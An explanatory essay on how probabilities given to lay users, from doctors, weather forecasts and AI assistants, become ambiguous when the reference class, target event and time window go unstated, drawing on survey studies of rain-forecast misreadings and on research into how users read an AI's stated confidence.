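# Stating the reference class when language models give probabilities to lay users

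## Why a percentage needs a class of cases

The reference class of a probability is the set of cases that the percentage is taken from, such as "people who take this drug" or "days with weather like tomorrow's". Doctors, weather forecasters and AI assistants often state a percentage without naming that set, and listeners then assume one, usually without noticing. People who ask AI assistants questions are often lay users, who have no training in statistics or in the subject they are asking about. The problem is much older than AI assistants, and a well-known example comes from medicine.

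*A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues, 2005) describes a psychiatrist who used to warn patients taking the antidepressant Prozac that they had a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem, such as impotence or loss of interest in sex. Many of them became anxious. He later began telling patients that out of every 10 people to whom he prescribed Prozac, three to five experience sexual problems. Patients seemed more at ease, and he realized that he had never checked how they understood the original wording. He had meant that 30–50% of his patients would have a problem, but many had thought that something would go wrong in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters.

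On the psychiatrist's reading, 50 to 70 of every 100 patients will have no problem at all. On the other reading, all 100 will have one at least some of the time. Gigerenzer adds in *Calculated Risks* (2002) that patients who heard the old wording asked no further questions, while those who heard the new one asked what to do if they were among the three to five. This is an anecdote from one practice, with no count of how many patients misread the sentence. Some of the relief may also have had little to do with understanding. Gigerenzer and Galesic (2012) remark in *Why do single event probabilities confuse patients?* that an optimist who hears "three to five patients out of 10" assumes the problem will affect other people. Still, the misreading had gone on for years before the psychiatrist noticed it.

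### The basic terms

The psychiatrist's old sentence, like "You have a 30% chance of nausea", gave a *single-event probability*, a probability stated for one event with no reference class. The *reference class* he had in mind was his patients on Prozac; a different doctor might mean everyone who took the drug in a trial. The *target event* is exactly what must happen, where and by when, for the prediction to count as having come true. "A sexual problem" is much too vague to specify one, unlike "at least 0.2 mm of rain at this address before midnight tomorrow".

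The *base rate* is how often an event happens in a reference class, before considering the details of an individual case. If 10 of every 100 people on a drug get headaches, the base rate is 10%, even if a particular patient's history suggests a different risk. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) includes a forecasting prompt with instructions for the model to first establish the base rate for the relevant reference class and anchor its initial estimate there.

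Stated probabilities are *calibrated* when they match outcomes, so that about 30% of all events given a 30% probability happen. Vranas (2001), in *Single-case probabilities and content-neutral norms*, gives an example of overconfidence in which someone reports 90% confidence in each of a series of answers but gets only 70% of them right. Calibration also depends on which cases are grouped together. Suppose a doctor tells each of 100 patients that their risk of a problem is 30%, and the problem then occurs in 5 patients in one half of the group and 25 in the other. The doctor is perfectly calibrated over all 100 patients but off by 20 percentage points in each half. Vranas accepts this general point for surgeons, but replies that a surgeon should still be calibrated over certain large sets of patients.

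### Misjudging the size and mistaking the class

A listener can misjudge how large 30% is, for example by treating it as next to nothing or by turning "3 in 10" into odds of 3 to 10, which is about 23%. A listener can also judge the size correctly but mistake what it is 30% of. The patients in the Prozac story applied 30–50% to the wrong things, but nothing suggests they were unsure how large it is. When Gigerenzer and colleagues surveyed people about rain forecasts, most of those who rephrased the 30% did so correctly, even when they disagreed about whether it referred to days, hours or area.

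These errors are worth distinguishing because they need different remedies. A lesson in arithmetic or a picture of 100 figures with 30 shaded may help the patient understand how large the percentage is, but neither shows whether it is a percentage of people or of nights.

Gigerenzer and Galesic tested whether people who are good with numbers are less likely to mistake the reference class. They asked 190 adults in Berlin what it means that taking a popular drug for depression carries "a 30–50% chance of developing a sexual problem", and split them into high and low scorers on a 12-item numeracy test. The figures are percentages of each group.

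| Reading of the sentence | Aged 60–77, high numeracy | Aged 60–77, low numeracy | Aged 18–35, high numeracy | Aged 18–35, low numeracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30–50% of patients will have sexual problems | 38 | 33 | 78 | 65 |
| Patients will have a problem in 30–50% of their encounters | 33 | 33 | 8 | 9 |
| Patients will find sex 30–50% less enjoyable | 10 | 21 | 6 | 12 |
| Something else | 19 | 13 | 8 | 14 |

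They conclude that numeracy made almost no difference. That is exactly right for how often people read the percentage as a share of encounters, as the psychiatrist's patients did. It slightly understates the difference in the younger group, where high scorers chose the share of patients 13 percentage points more often than low scorers, although with 74 and 43 people a gap of that size could be chance. Age mattered far more than numeracy. Among the older respondents, a third of the high scorers still thought of encounters, but that group had only 21 people, so the exact share is uncertain.

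### Frequency and degree of belief

"Probability" has more than one meaning. On the frequency reading, it is the share of cases in a reference class in which the event occurs, so the Prozac sentence has no definite meaning until somebody names the class. The same person also belongs to many classes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives the example of its author's chance of living to 80, which presumably differs depending on whether the class is males, non-smokers or philosophy professors with two vowels in their surname. How to choose among such classes is a separate problem. On the degree-of-belief reading, a probability measures how confident somebody is, usually defined in terms of a bet. Suppose a ticket pays one dollar if an event happens and nothing otherwise. If you think 30 cents is a fair price for either buying or selling it, your degree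 of belief in the event is 0.3. Murphy and Winkler defined rain forecasts this way in a 1971 passage quoted by Gigerenzer and colleagues, where a probability of 3/10 means that the forecaster is indifferent between three dollars for sure and ten dollars if measurable rain falls.

Vranas argues in reply to Gigerenzer that the psychiatrist's sentence needed no reference class if it expressed a degree of belief. "I am 30–50% confident that you will develop a sexual problem" is about one particular patient, and it is unambiguous provided that the meaning of "sexual problem" is clear. Vranas grants that the story shows a miscommunication but denies that it shows anything wrong with single-event probabilities as such.

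He seems right about the concept, but the proviso is important because a bet needs a definite outcome to pay out on. The outcome could be one bad night in the first month, or only a loss of interest that lasts as long as the treatment. The patients who thought of their encounters had the wrong bet in mind, and the degree-of-belief reading did no more to correct them than the frequency reading would have. Checking a belief against the world also requires a class of cases, since a forecaster's accuracy depends on how often it rained over all the days with the same forecast. Frank Ramsey, who did much to found the degree-of-belief reading, held that one's confidence that a given yellow toadstool is unwholesome should in general equal the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome.

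Going from a class to one person is not straightforward either. If three to five of every ten patients have a problem, each patient may run the same risk, or, as Vranas points out, three to five of them may have a mechanism that the drug always triggers while the rest have none. *On Individual Risk* (2014) concludes that no way of deriving an individual's risk from group frequencies is entirely satisfactory, and that even an approach that starts from the individual gives values that depend on the information specified. A doctor with a fuller history of the same patient could justifiably give a different number.

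### Where a model's number comes from

A language model, the kind of program behind AI assistants, can produce a percentage in three ways. It can repeat a figure from a document in its training data or from a web page that the system retrieved for the question. It can calculate a figure from data, for instance reporting 12% when a user's spreadsheet shows that 24 of 200 deliveries were late. Or it can give its own estimate, with no count behind it. The forecasting prompt in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) requires this third kind of figure. The model receives an event, a closing time and a list of outcomes, and must return a probability between 0 and 1 for each outcome with nothing to look up.

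Researchers disagree about what such an estimate represents. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model's statement of confidence is just more text, because the model has learned how people express confidence and not how often they are right. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found that reported confidence reflects more than learned phrasing. When they altered a model's internal state just after its answer, the confidence it then reported rose or fell accordingly, and that state held information beyond the probability the model had assigned to the words of the answer. But they studied confidence in short factual answers, not the probability of future events, and a number based on a real internal evaluation can still be badly calibrated.

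All of these routes can end in the same words. Take the sentence "There is about a 20% chance of nausea with this medicine."

| Route | How the model might have reached 20% | What it is 20% of |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated | A leaflet reports nausea in 20 of 100 trial participants | Participants in that trial |
| Calculated | The user's file lists 45 patients, and 9 of them had nausea | Patients in that file |
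| Estimated | The model has no figure for this medicine and judges from similar ones | No counted class; a degree of belief, open to checking only alongside other events given 20% |

A model may also combine these routes. It may look up a base rate and then adjust it for the user's age, so the final figure is an estimate rather than a count. Arithmetic alone does not turn an estimate into a finding. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains forecasting agents, includes a prompt instructing the model to skip any computation whose inputs it would have to invent, because a simulation run on guesses still produces a guess.

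A citation does not always show where a number came from. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested this on six small open models in *Cited but Unused*. They replaced a value in the retrieved passages, typically a date, with a false one and asked the question again. A model that still gave the original value was answering from memory. Depending on the model, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims they could test came from memory. In the four larger models, 89–100% of these claims still carried a citation, much like the claims that came from the passages. The rates varied with how far the false value was from the original, and the largest model had about 15 billion parameters, so they may not apply to the assistants that most people now use.

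The other obvious check is to ask the model. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) gave models a short document and a factual question, then asked whether the answer had come from the document or from the model's own knowledge. Swapping the document after the answer never changed what the model reported. Copying in the internal state from another run with the same question and answer but a different document changed the report in every eligible case. The report therefore depends on something left over from producing the answer, which is encouraging, but the experiments do not establish how accurate such reports are in general.

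### What a complete statement supplies

A complete statement of a probability includes the target event, the class of cases, the time window and the source of the number. Even the psychiatrist's improved sentence is incomplete by this standard. It includes the class and roughly indicates the event, but it gives no time window, and a patient could not tell whether the psychiatrist had counted his own patients or taken the figure from a trial.

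A percentage's meaning can change greatly with the time window. Gigerenzer and Galesic quote a US public health agency's statement that condoms are "85-98% effective at preventing pregnancy", and note that a woman might take this to mean she would get pregnant 2–15% of the times she has sex. If each occasion carried an independent 2% risk, a couple who had sex twice a week would have about an 88% chance of a pregnancy within a year. Other websites explain that such failure rates are the number of women out of 100 who have an unplanned pregnancy in the first year of using a method.

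Mentioning a group near the number may not make the reference class clear. Gigerenzer and Galesic also cite an announcement that children taking antidepressants had "about a 4% chance" of developing suicidal thoughts or behaviour, which a parent could read as 4% of the time or 4% of the pills. They add that some patients misinterpret risks even when the class is stated, so stating it is necessary but not sufficient.

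Users also make their own assumptions about where a number comes from when the answer doesn't say. Some people interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) took an AI system's stated confidence as a sign that it had already verified its answer. In the nausea example, a complete answer based on a leaflet might be: "In the trial described in the manufacturer's leaflet, 20 of every 100 people who took this medicine reported nausea at least once in the first 12 weeks." If the model has no such figure, the answer needs different wording, such as "I have no count for this medicine. Judging from similar ones, I estimate that about 20 of every 100 adults who start it would have nausea at least once in the first 12 weeks."

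## What people think "30% chance of rain" means

Few probabilities reach as many people as the chance of rain. Public forecasts in the United States have included one since 1965. A national survey of 1,520 people found that 96% of American adults use weather forecasts and see almost four a day on average, according to *Not as gloomy as we thought* (Juanchich and Sirota, 2019). Yet most studies have found that many people don't know the reference class for the chance of rain, which suggests that seeing a percentage often isn't enough to learn its reference class. The studies disagree about how many people get it wrong, and some of the wrong answers come from the way researchers asked the question.

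### The official definition

The US National Weather Service, as quoted by Gigerenzer and colleagues, defines the probability of precipitation as the likelihood that a measurable amount (about 0.2 mm, or 0.01 inch) will fall during a stated period "at any given point in the forecast area". The probability therefore refers to rain at one place, such as your own garden, whether it lasts five minutes or all day.

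The Weather Service's formula for this number combines two judgements:

probability of precipitation = C × A

C is the forecaster's confidence that measurable rain will fall somewhere in the forecast area, and A is the share of the area that will get rain if any falls. The chance of rain in your garden is C × A, because rain must fall somewhere in the area, which has probability C, and then reach your garden, which has probability A if you have no reason to think your garden is more or less likely to get rain than the rest of the area.

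Two very different kinds of day can produce the same 30%.

| | A broad band of rain that may miss the area | Scattered showers that are certain to come |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that it rains somewhere (C) | 50% | 100% |
| Share of the area that gets wet if it does (A) | 60% | 30% |
| Published probability | 50% × 60% = 30% | 100% × 30% = 30% |
| Of 100 such days, days with rain somewhere in the area | 50 | 100 |
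| Of 100 such days, days with rain at a given address | 30 | 30 |

Someone who takes the forecast to mean "it will rain in 30% of the area" is right about the showers. That reading is wrong for the band of rain, because on any single day either 60% of the area gets wet or none of it does. *Not as gloomy as we thought* also points out that under the US definition the area reading is correct only when rain is certain. The mistake is understandable, because 30% of the area gets wet in both columns when averaged over all 100 days. But the area reading leaves out the possibility that tomorrow will be dry everywhere.

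A subtler mistake is to read 30% as the chance of rain *somewhere* in the area. That chance is 50% in the first column and 100% in the second. It is never lower than the chance at a typical address, so people who make this mistake underestimate it.

### Forecasters disagree too

Forecasters do not all use the US definition. *Not as gloomy as we thought* describes a method that uses an ensemble, a set of computer model runs with slightly different starting conditions. The probability comes mainly from the share of runs in which at least 1 mm of rain falls anywhere in the area at any time during the period. This method, applied literally to the two kinds of day in the table, would give 50% and 100%, while the US formula gives 30% for both. Juanchich and Sirota add that agencies do not always publish how they calculate the figure, perhaps because professionals have not agreed on a method.

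When Gigerenzer and colleagues consulted European weather authorities in the early 2000s, they found explanations that conflicted with each other and were sometimes contradictory in themselves. The Dutch weather institute's website said that a higher percentage meant the meteorologist was more certain, but also included a table in which 30–70% meant rain "in some places". A member of the institute said that the people they asked, including meteorologists, variously took the percentage to mean a share of the time, a share of the region or one case out of ten. The Italian town of Sirmione told visitors to its website that 70% does not mean rain for 70% of the time or in 70% of the region, but seven chances in ten of rain somewhere in the region, which is the wrong target event under the US definition. In Greece, meteorologists sometimes met just before a television broadcast to debate until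 they reached a consensus.

Some of this disagreement is about what a probability is, since one definition in the literature is the bet that Murphy and Winkler described, but much of it is more mundane. *Where Are We and What's Next* (Bell, Ripberger and colleagues, 2020) notes that even the US National Weather Service's own products convey probability in different ways, largely because their reference classes differ. Even trained staff can misread a forecast, and the public is unlikely to do better. In *Weather Literacy in Times of Climate Change* (Fleischhut, Herzog and Hertwig, 2020), 21% of 144 German weather service employees who had relevant training and worked on meteorological questions took a 30% chance of rain to mean rain in 30% of the area.

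### Rain at your house or rain somewhere

By the late 1970s, some American meteorologists wanted to drop percentages from rain forecasts because surveys had found that many people could not explain them. Murphy, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980) pointed out in *Misinterpretations of Precipitation Probability Forecasts* that, as far as they knew, nobody had checked whether people understood forecasts in words any better.

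The study's participants were 79 residents of Eugene, Oregon, most of them students who had answered an advertisement in the campus newspaper. Their questionnaire had one question about what a 30% forecast means and another about what "precipitation is likely today" means. Each question had four possible answers, shown in the rows below. The figures are percentages of those who answered.

| What the forecast is about | "30%" | "Likely" |
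|---|---|---|
| Rain at any one particular point (correct) | 39 | 28 |
| Rain somewhere in the area | 56 | 44 |
| How long it will rain | 3 | 14 |
| How much of the area will get rain | 3 | 14 |

The gap between 39% and 28% could be due to chance, but the words did no better than the number. People also had little trouble with the number itself. Asked about an 80% forecast, 90% chose the correct restatement, and they did about as well when it was worded as "20% chance of no precipitation". On a similar question about a 20% forecast, 65% were right, and most of the others chose an answer that was wrong only because it specified rain on *exactly* 2 of 10 occasions. Murphy and colleagues concluded that people understand the probability but misunderstand the event it refers to.

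That seems right, although the 56% is not very solid. The two popular answers were long sentences that differed mainly in whether the rain fell at a particular point, "for example, at your house", or "in at least one place". In earlier trials of the questionnaire with 236 people in four other American towns and cities, 51% chose the point and 43% the area, so the majority was reversed. Many people may never have considered the difference before they were asked.

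### Days, hours or area

Gigerenzer and colleagues thought the problem was the missing reference class, and agreed that it was not arithmetic. In autumn 2002 they asked 750 people in public places in five cities what "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" means. The choices were rain in 30% of the region, for 30% of the time, or on 30% of days like tomorrow. Meteorologists intend the third meaning.

In New York, two-thirds chose days and about a quarter chose time. In Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens, time was the most common choice, and only between a fifth and a third chose days. People in those four cities also most often picked days as the *least* appropriate answer. "A percentage of days is most absurd," one person in Milan said. Some respondents gave other interpretations when they answered in their own words. Several thought that 3 out of 10 meteorologists expected rain, and a woman in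 Berlin thought that 30 of every 100 clouds in the sky would be black. A young woman in Athens came close to the intended meaning when she said that if we had 100 lives, it would rain tomorrow in 30 of them.

The cities differed in how long their residents had lived with such forecasts, from New York, which had them from 1965, to Athens, where the mass media did not report them at all. But familiarity explained little about how people answered. Amsterdam's forecasts had included percentages since 1975, yet its residents did no better than the other Europeans. People who had spent more of their lives with probabilistic forecasts were only slightly more likely to choose the "days" interpretation (a correlation of 0.2).

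The survey answer "30% of the days like tomorrow" doesn't specify where the rain falls. Someone who expects rain *somewhere in the region* on 30% of such days would choose that answer and count as correct, while making the same mistake that most people made in Eugene. Murphy and colleagues tested whether people understood the target event, while Gigerenzer and colleagues tested whether they understood the reference class, and a person can get one right and the other wrong.

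Morss, Demuth and Lazo asked the American public about both the reference class and the event in a survey published in 2008, and *Not as gloomy as we thought* recounts the results. For a 60% forecast, 29% of respondents correctly chose days as the class, rather than time, region or the share of forecasters who expect rain. When asked, in effect, where and for how long rain was likely, 19% correctly chose "at any one particular point". Only 7% got both right. About 5.5% (29% of 19%) would have done so if the two answers had been unrelated, so people who knew the class were hardly more likely to know the event.

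The national survey's 29% is also far below the two-thirds in New York. The national survey offered more wrong answers and an "I don't know" option, and it used a 60% chance of rain rather than 30%. The New York survey sampled only 103 people, all in one city. I trust the national figure more as a description of Americans, but a difference this large is a reason to be suspicious of any single figure.

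### What people say without a list of answers

When researchers let people explain a forecast in their own words, most restate it. In Eugene, 58% of those who answered gave something like "the likelihood of rain is 3 in 10". Another 24% gave a frequency, such as rain on 30 out of 100 days like these. In *How Forecasts Expressing Uncertainty are Perceived by UK Students*, Peachey, Schultz and colleagues (2013) asked 92 students in Manchester about a 60% chance of rain. Of these students, 66% restated the forecast and only 4% explained it as a frequency of days, but explanations in terms of time or area were also uncommon.

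Peachey and colleagues suggest two explanations. The students may have thought the forecast was clear enough as it stood, or they may not have known what it meant and preferred not to show it. We therefore can't tell whether a student who restated the number understood it.

A third possibility is that many people have no particular reference class in mind. They know that 60% is more than 30%, which is usually all they need. When a survey asks them to choose between hours, area and days, they have to pick one, so the researcher can record a misreading they did not have before the survey. This cannot be the whole explanation, because some people volunteer the wrong class without seeing a list. But the share of people who choose "30% of the time" from a list is probably higher than the share who already believed it.

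### Treating rain as certain

The time and area readings both assume that it will definitely rain tomorrow and leave only when or where uncertain. Susan Joslyn, a psychologist at the University of Washington, and her colleagues tested this directly with more than 450 college students in the Pacific Northwest. The University of Washington's *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009) describes three experiments.

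In the first experiment, each student saw a forecast with a low or a high chance of rain and an icon, such as a cloud, a pie chart or a bar. Students then answered two questions, about how much of the time it would rain and over roughly what area. The correct answer to both was "can't tell from this forecast", and 43% of students got both right. The second experiment used open questions about similar forecasts. Few students explained the probability at all, and a similar share answered correctly as in the first experiment.

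The third experiment compared three formats: the usual chance of rain, the chance of rain together with the chance of no rain, and the chance of rain with a pie chart underneath. Overall, 52% of students got both questions right. Students were significantly less likely to make mistakes when the forecast also gave the chance of no rain. *Not as gloomy as we thought* reports that about 64% answered correctly with this format, but the group had only 33 people, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

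The pictures had mixed results. *Communicating Probability Forecasts* (Mylne, 2023), a review for the UK's Met Office, reports from a summary of the experiments that the pie chart also helped somewhat, perhaps because the empty part of the circle stands for the chance of no rain. But Peachey and colleagues point out that a pie chart with raindrops filling 25% of it led some people to think of 25% of the area or the time, which is understandable because a circle a quarter full of rain looks quite like a map.

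Joslyn explains the errors differently from Gigerenzer and colleagues. She thinks it takes effort to keep several possible outcomes in mind, each with its own probability and consequences, so some people settle on one and treat it as certain, perhaps without noticing. If they settle on rain, they still need to read the 30% as a percentage of something, and they are likely to choose the day or the forecast area.

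The best remedy depends on why people misread the forecast. If they misread it only because nobody has named the reference class, naming it should be enough. If they have already decided that it will rain, they may not take in a sentence about "days like tomorrow", and a plain reminder that it may well stay dry could help more.

### Testing whether naming the class helps

Gigerenzer and colleagues thought that adding one explanation would easily reduce the confusion. They suggested, but did not test, telling people that at least a trace of rain falls in 3 out of 10 cases when meteorologists make this prediction, and that the percentage is not about how long, where or how much it rains.

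Juanchich and Sirota (2016), in *How to improve people's interpretation of probabilities of precipitation*, tested two possible reasons people misread chances of rain, in two studies with 1,337 people from the UK and the US. One was the missing reference class. The other was the percentage sign, which people use for chances ("a 30% chance") but also for shares of a whole ("30% of the garden"). If the percentage sign caused the confusion, a forecast with a probability word such as "unlikely" should confuse people less.

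Most participants misinterpreted the forecasts. *Not as gloomy as we thought* later reported that about 3 in 10 thought the percentage referred to time and 2 in 10 to the region. Naming the reference class helped only when the forecast also stated the target area. Using probability words did not help. Juanchich and Sirota checked both conclusions with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit the hypotheses of an effect and of no effect. This gives the negative result on words more weight than a mere failure to find a difference. It also agrees with the Eugene result, where "likely" did no better than "30%".

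The area may matter so much because "rain on 30% of the days like tomorrow" doesn't tell readers where it will rain, so they look to the percentage for that information. A person who reads "rain in central Leeds" has less reason to interpret the 30% as a share of Yorkshire. This is a guess, but it would also explain why the two diagnoses from 1980 and 2005 each seemed to fit. The forecast lacked both a clear event and a clear reference class, so supplying one still left the other unclear.

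The result is evidence against the simplest version of the remedy, but not against naming the reference class in general, since naming it worked when the rest of the sentence was worded properly. Even then, the benefit is probably limited. *Not as gloomy as we thought* reviews attempts to improve these forecasts with other formats and explanations, and concludes that they brought slight improvements at best.

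### A clearer correct answer

In their later paper, Juanchich and Sirota examined the surveys themselves. They suspected that people avoided the "days like tomorrow" answer partly because it is hard to understand. Readers have to work out what counts as a day like tomorrow before tomorrow has happened.

They wrote an alternative meant to be easier to follow, in which rain falls "according to 30% of the ensemble of tomorrow's forecasts". They then asked 92 Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk to rate it, the days reading and three incorrect interpretations of a 30% forecast. Participants rated the days reading lowest for ease of understanding, ease of imagining, usefulness and correctness. About a third rated it "absolutely incomprehensible", and 43.5% found it not at all easy to imagine. People who found it harder to follow also thought it less correct.

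The new wording scored better than the days reading on all three counts. Juanchich and Sirota then asked 114 other Mechanical Turk workers to choose between the new wording, the time and region answers, and "other". Among those who didn't choose "other", 67% picked the correct answer, compared with 53% in an earlier sample from the same website that had seen the days wording. Including those who chose "other", 59% picked the correct answer.

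The wording of the correct answer does seem to matter, and earlier surveys probably understated how well the public understands the forecast. The size of the effect is less certain, because the 67% and the 53% come from separate groups surveyed at different times, and the groups may have differed in other ways.

The wording of the new answer is also a problem. In a pilot study, 121 people matched each interpretation to what someone would count to work out the probability. For the new wording, 60% chose simulations, but 29% chose forecasters. Some people evidently took "30% of the ensemble of tomorrow's forecasts" to mean that 3 in 10 forecasters expect rain, which is one of the classic misreadings. The main study did not offer that misreading as a separate answer, so anyone who held it could have chosen the "correct" option and raised the score.

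A second question in the same study avoids this difficulty because it did not mention any class. It asked which statement was absolutely true of the forecast. 73% chose the statement that it was not certain to rain at all, while 24.5% thought that rain was certain and only the place or the time was in doubt. A third question asked about the chance of rain at "one specific place". Answers to it were almost unrelated to answers to the other two. Juanchich and Sirota took this as a sign that it measured something else and left it out of the analysis. It may have measured how people understood the target event, which also seemed to be separate from how they understood the class in the survey by Morss and colleagues.

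Researchers had already scored different reference classes as correct: days with weather like tomorrow's and simulations of tomorrow. In Germany, Fleischhut and colleagues used another, the days for which meteorologists issue this forecast. These classes give the same percentage only if the forecasts are calibrated, which the American Meteorological Society's *Enhancing Weather Information with Probability Forecasts* calls highly desirable. If it rains on 35% of the days when a forecaster says 20%, then "20% of the days with this forecast" is false, even though "20% of the simulations" may be true.

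### How many people misread the forecast

The German survey is the best evidence about a whole population. In January 2017, interviewers visited 1,004 people aged 14 to 93, in a sample designed to be nationally representative, and read them three interpretations of a 30% chance of rain. Only 23% chose the correct one, that it rains on 30% of the days for which meteorologists issue this forecast, while 47% chose rain in 30% of the area. This is no better than the Berlin result from 15 years earlier, although weather apps had presumably made percentages much more familiar by then.

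The criticism in *Not as gloomy as we thought* applies here as well, since "the days for which this forecast is issued" is not easy to understand when a stranger reads it aloud. Among the weather service's own staff, 77% chose it, but they answered online and most of them presumably knew what to look for. A simpler phrase might have raised the public's 23% considerably, but it is hard to believe that it would have tripled that figure.

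Across the studies, around half of the people in American and British samples choose a wrong class when they have to choose one, as do more than half in continental Europe. These figures mix real misunderstanding with awkward answers and forced choices. The share who think a 30% forecast guarantees some rain is a better measure of serious misunderstanding. That share was about a quarter in the 2019 study, but the participants were younger and better educated than the average American, so it is probably higher among the general public.

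All of these samples come from the United States and Europe, and research on risk communication in general has a similar imbalance. *Communicating Uncertain Climate Futures* (2025), a review of earlier reviews of that research, found a bias towards North American and European studies, and most of the reviews it covered were about health.

### Whether misreading changes decisions

Gigerenzer and colleagues also asked their 750 respondents at what chance of rain they would take an umbrella for an errand of about an hour on foot. The average threshold was 55.9% for people who chose the days interpretation, 53.5% for time and 50.6% for region. People who think rain is certain should take an umbrella at a lower stated chance, and they did, but the differences were small.

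This is less reassuring than it looks, because the misreadings do little harm when someone is making a decision about an hour's walk. If it will rain in 30% of the region and you don't know which 30%, the chance of rain on your street is still 30%. If it will rain for 30% of the day, the chance of rain at a random moment is also 30%, and somewhat higher over a whole hour. A walker would therefore make roughly the same decision under either misreading as under the correct reading.

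The difference between these readings matters when a decision depends on the whole day or the whole area. A farmer who needs a dry day to harvest can reasonably go ahead on a 20% chance of rain. If he thinks it will rain for 20% of the day, he will wait, and *Not as gloomy as we thought* suggests that he may lose part of his crop. If a manager who keeps crews ready to clear flooded roads across a county uses the area reading, she will expect 30% of the county to need attention on every day with the band of rain from the first table. In fact, her crews will have nothing to do on half of those days and twice that area to cover on the other half.

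There is little direct evidence that misreading the forecast changes what people do. In the first of Joslyn's experiments, students who misread the forecast were more likely to say they would wear a hooded jacket or carry an umbrella. That fits the idea that they took rain as certain, but they were only reporting their intentions on a questionnaire. The University of Washington's account does not give the size of the difference.

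Who is deciding and what is at stake seem to matter more than the reference class. Peachey and colleagues asked their students at what chance of rain they would move a picnic indoors, and the most common answer was 60%. They also asked at what chance of a 40°C temperature the students would prepare for it if they worked with elderly people who could become ill, and most chose between 10% and 50%. Answers to both questions varied widely. A gap of five percentage points between two readings of the forecast is small compared with the differences between people or between the two situations.

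People also make better choices with a percentage than without one, even though many of them could not define it. Mylne describes an online game, run by Elisabeth Stephens and colleagues, in which more than 8,000 players decided when and where to sell ice cream. Players who saw the probability of rain scored better on average than those who didn't, and especially better than those who saw only a weather symbol, who greatly overestimated the chance of rain. In *Communicating Probability Information in Weather Forecasts*, Ripberger and colleagues (2022) reviewed a much wider literature, which Mylne puts at 327 relevant studies. They found that average people can make sense of probabilities if they are presented well, and that probabilities then generally improve decisions.

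Their review focused on whether probabilities help people decide how to protect themselves, not whether people know the reference class. A player can sell more ice cream by going where the chance of rain is 20% instead of 60% without knowing what the 20% is a percentage of. Mylne's summary of the review also overstates one result. It says "the vast majority" of people interpret the forecast correctly when the correct answer is easy to read, but in the study behind this claim, 67% did, or 59% of everyone who took part.

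Removing the percentages would not help, because people greatly overestimate the chance of an event when the forecast gives no number. Fleischhut and colleagues asked the German public to imagine ten summer days on which the forecast predicted a thunderstorm for the next afternoon. About eight of the ten thunderstorms would not arrive, but the public's median guess was four, and even the weather service's staff guessed only five.

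Misreading the reference class may damage trust more than it damages any single decision. Fleischhut and colleagues point out that someone who expects rain in 30% of the area will count a day that stays dry everywhere as a false alarm. In the band-of-rain example, 50 of every 100 days with a 30% forecast stay dry everywhere, so a perfectly calibrated forecaster would seem to this person to be wrong half the time.

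## Separating the chance of an event from the AI's confidence in its answer

When an AI assistant adds "85%" to an answer, the number may be the chance of an event or the AI's confidence in its answer. Whoever writes or specifies the answer first has to decide which it is, because the two have different reference classes. A 10% chance of nausea refers to a share of patients, while *stated confidence*, the probability that an AI system gives for its own answer being correct, refers to a share of answers.

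### Five readings of "85%"

Suppose someone asks whether a new medicine will make them drowsy. The assistant replies that it can, recommends taking it in the evening without alcohol, and ends with "85%". The user could interpret that number in at least five ways.

| What the user takes 85% to be | 85 of every 100... |
|---|---|
| How often the event happens | people who take the medicine become drowsy |
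| The chance that the answer is right | answers with this confidence are right |
| How much of the answer is right | statements in the answer are right |
| How much of the answer matches its source | statements in the answer agree with the page it cites |
| How many authorities agree | experts or sources on the subject support the answer |

Even the last reading is plausible. *Beyond Predictions* (2025) explains that in some older kinds of AI system, the confidence score can be the proportion of the system's small internal models that give a particular answer.

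If the assistant says "Your parcel will arrive by Friday" with 85% confidence, the chance of the event and the chance that the answer is right are the same number, because the answer is right exactly when the parcel arrives by Friday. These two readings differ when the answer itself contains a probability, such as "one in ten people get a headache".

The difference between the second and third readings grows with the length of the answer. If an answer contains ten statements whose errors are independent, and the whole answer has an 85% chance of being right, each statement has about a 98% chance of being right. If instead each statement has an 85% chance, the whole answer has only about a 20% chance.

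A single score also doesn't show which parts of an answer are uncertain. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to highlight anything that seemed uncertain in long answers from a language model. The participants marked single words, sentences, whole passages and the connections between statements.

More detailed scores are not clearly the solution, though. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with AI answers, half of which were wrong. Participants saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, one for each reasoning step, one for each word, or none. People with word scores agreed with the AI more often, and people with step scores did less checking elsewhere. No format reliably made participants' own answers more accurate. The word scores were based on the probability the model assigned to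 each word, which is a poor guide to whether the claim containing it is true.

### What users say confidence means

The best evidence that users hold conflicting readings comes from the interviews in *When Should I Trust This?*. In March 2025, the researchers held one-hour interviews with eight Americans aged 16 to 29 who used AI weekly or daily. They showed participants mock-ups of a chatbot answering a question about a medicine's side effects, with labels such as "high confidence" or percentages such as 85% and 30%.

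Some interviewees took the percentage as the probability that the response was correct. Others took it as the proportion of the response that was accurate, or the proportion that came from the cited source. One of them took it to suggest that the answer was "100% accurate to what the source said". Several people switched between interpretations during the same interview, so a designer can't simply find out which interpretation a user has and write for that one.

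The researchers also mention agreement among sources as a reading, but only when they discuss their results. It may have come from their own mock-ups, one of which expressed high confidence as "reliable sources agree". They don't report anyone reading the percentage as the share of patients with a side effect, which is unsurprising because the mock-ups put the number underneath the answer and labelled it as confidence. That reading would be much more likely if the percentage appeared in the middle of a sentence about side effects.

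Most interviewees preferred percentages to labels because numbers seemed more exact. Some reasonably objected that a percentage is vague without an explanation of what it represents.

The researchers then surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly. For health and medical advice, 79% considered it important to know when a chatbot is not confident, compared with 59% for everyday information. Yet asking the AI for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways of checking an answer. The researchers did not ask people what they thought such a rating would mean.

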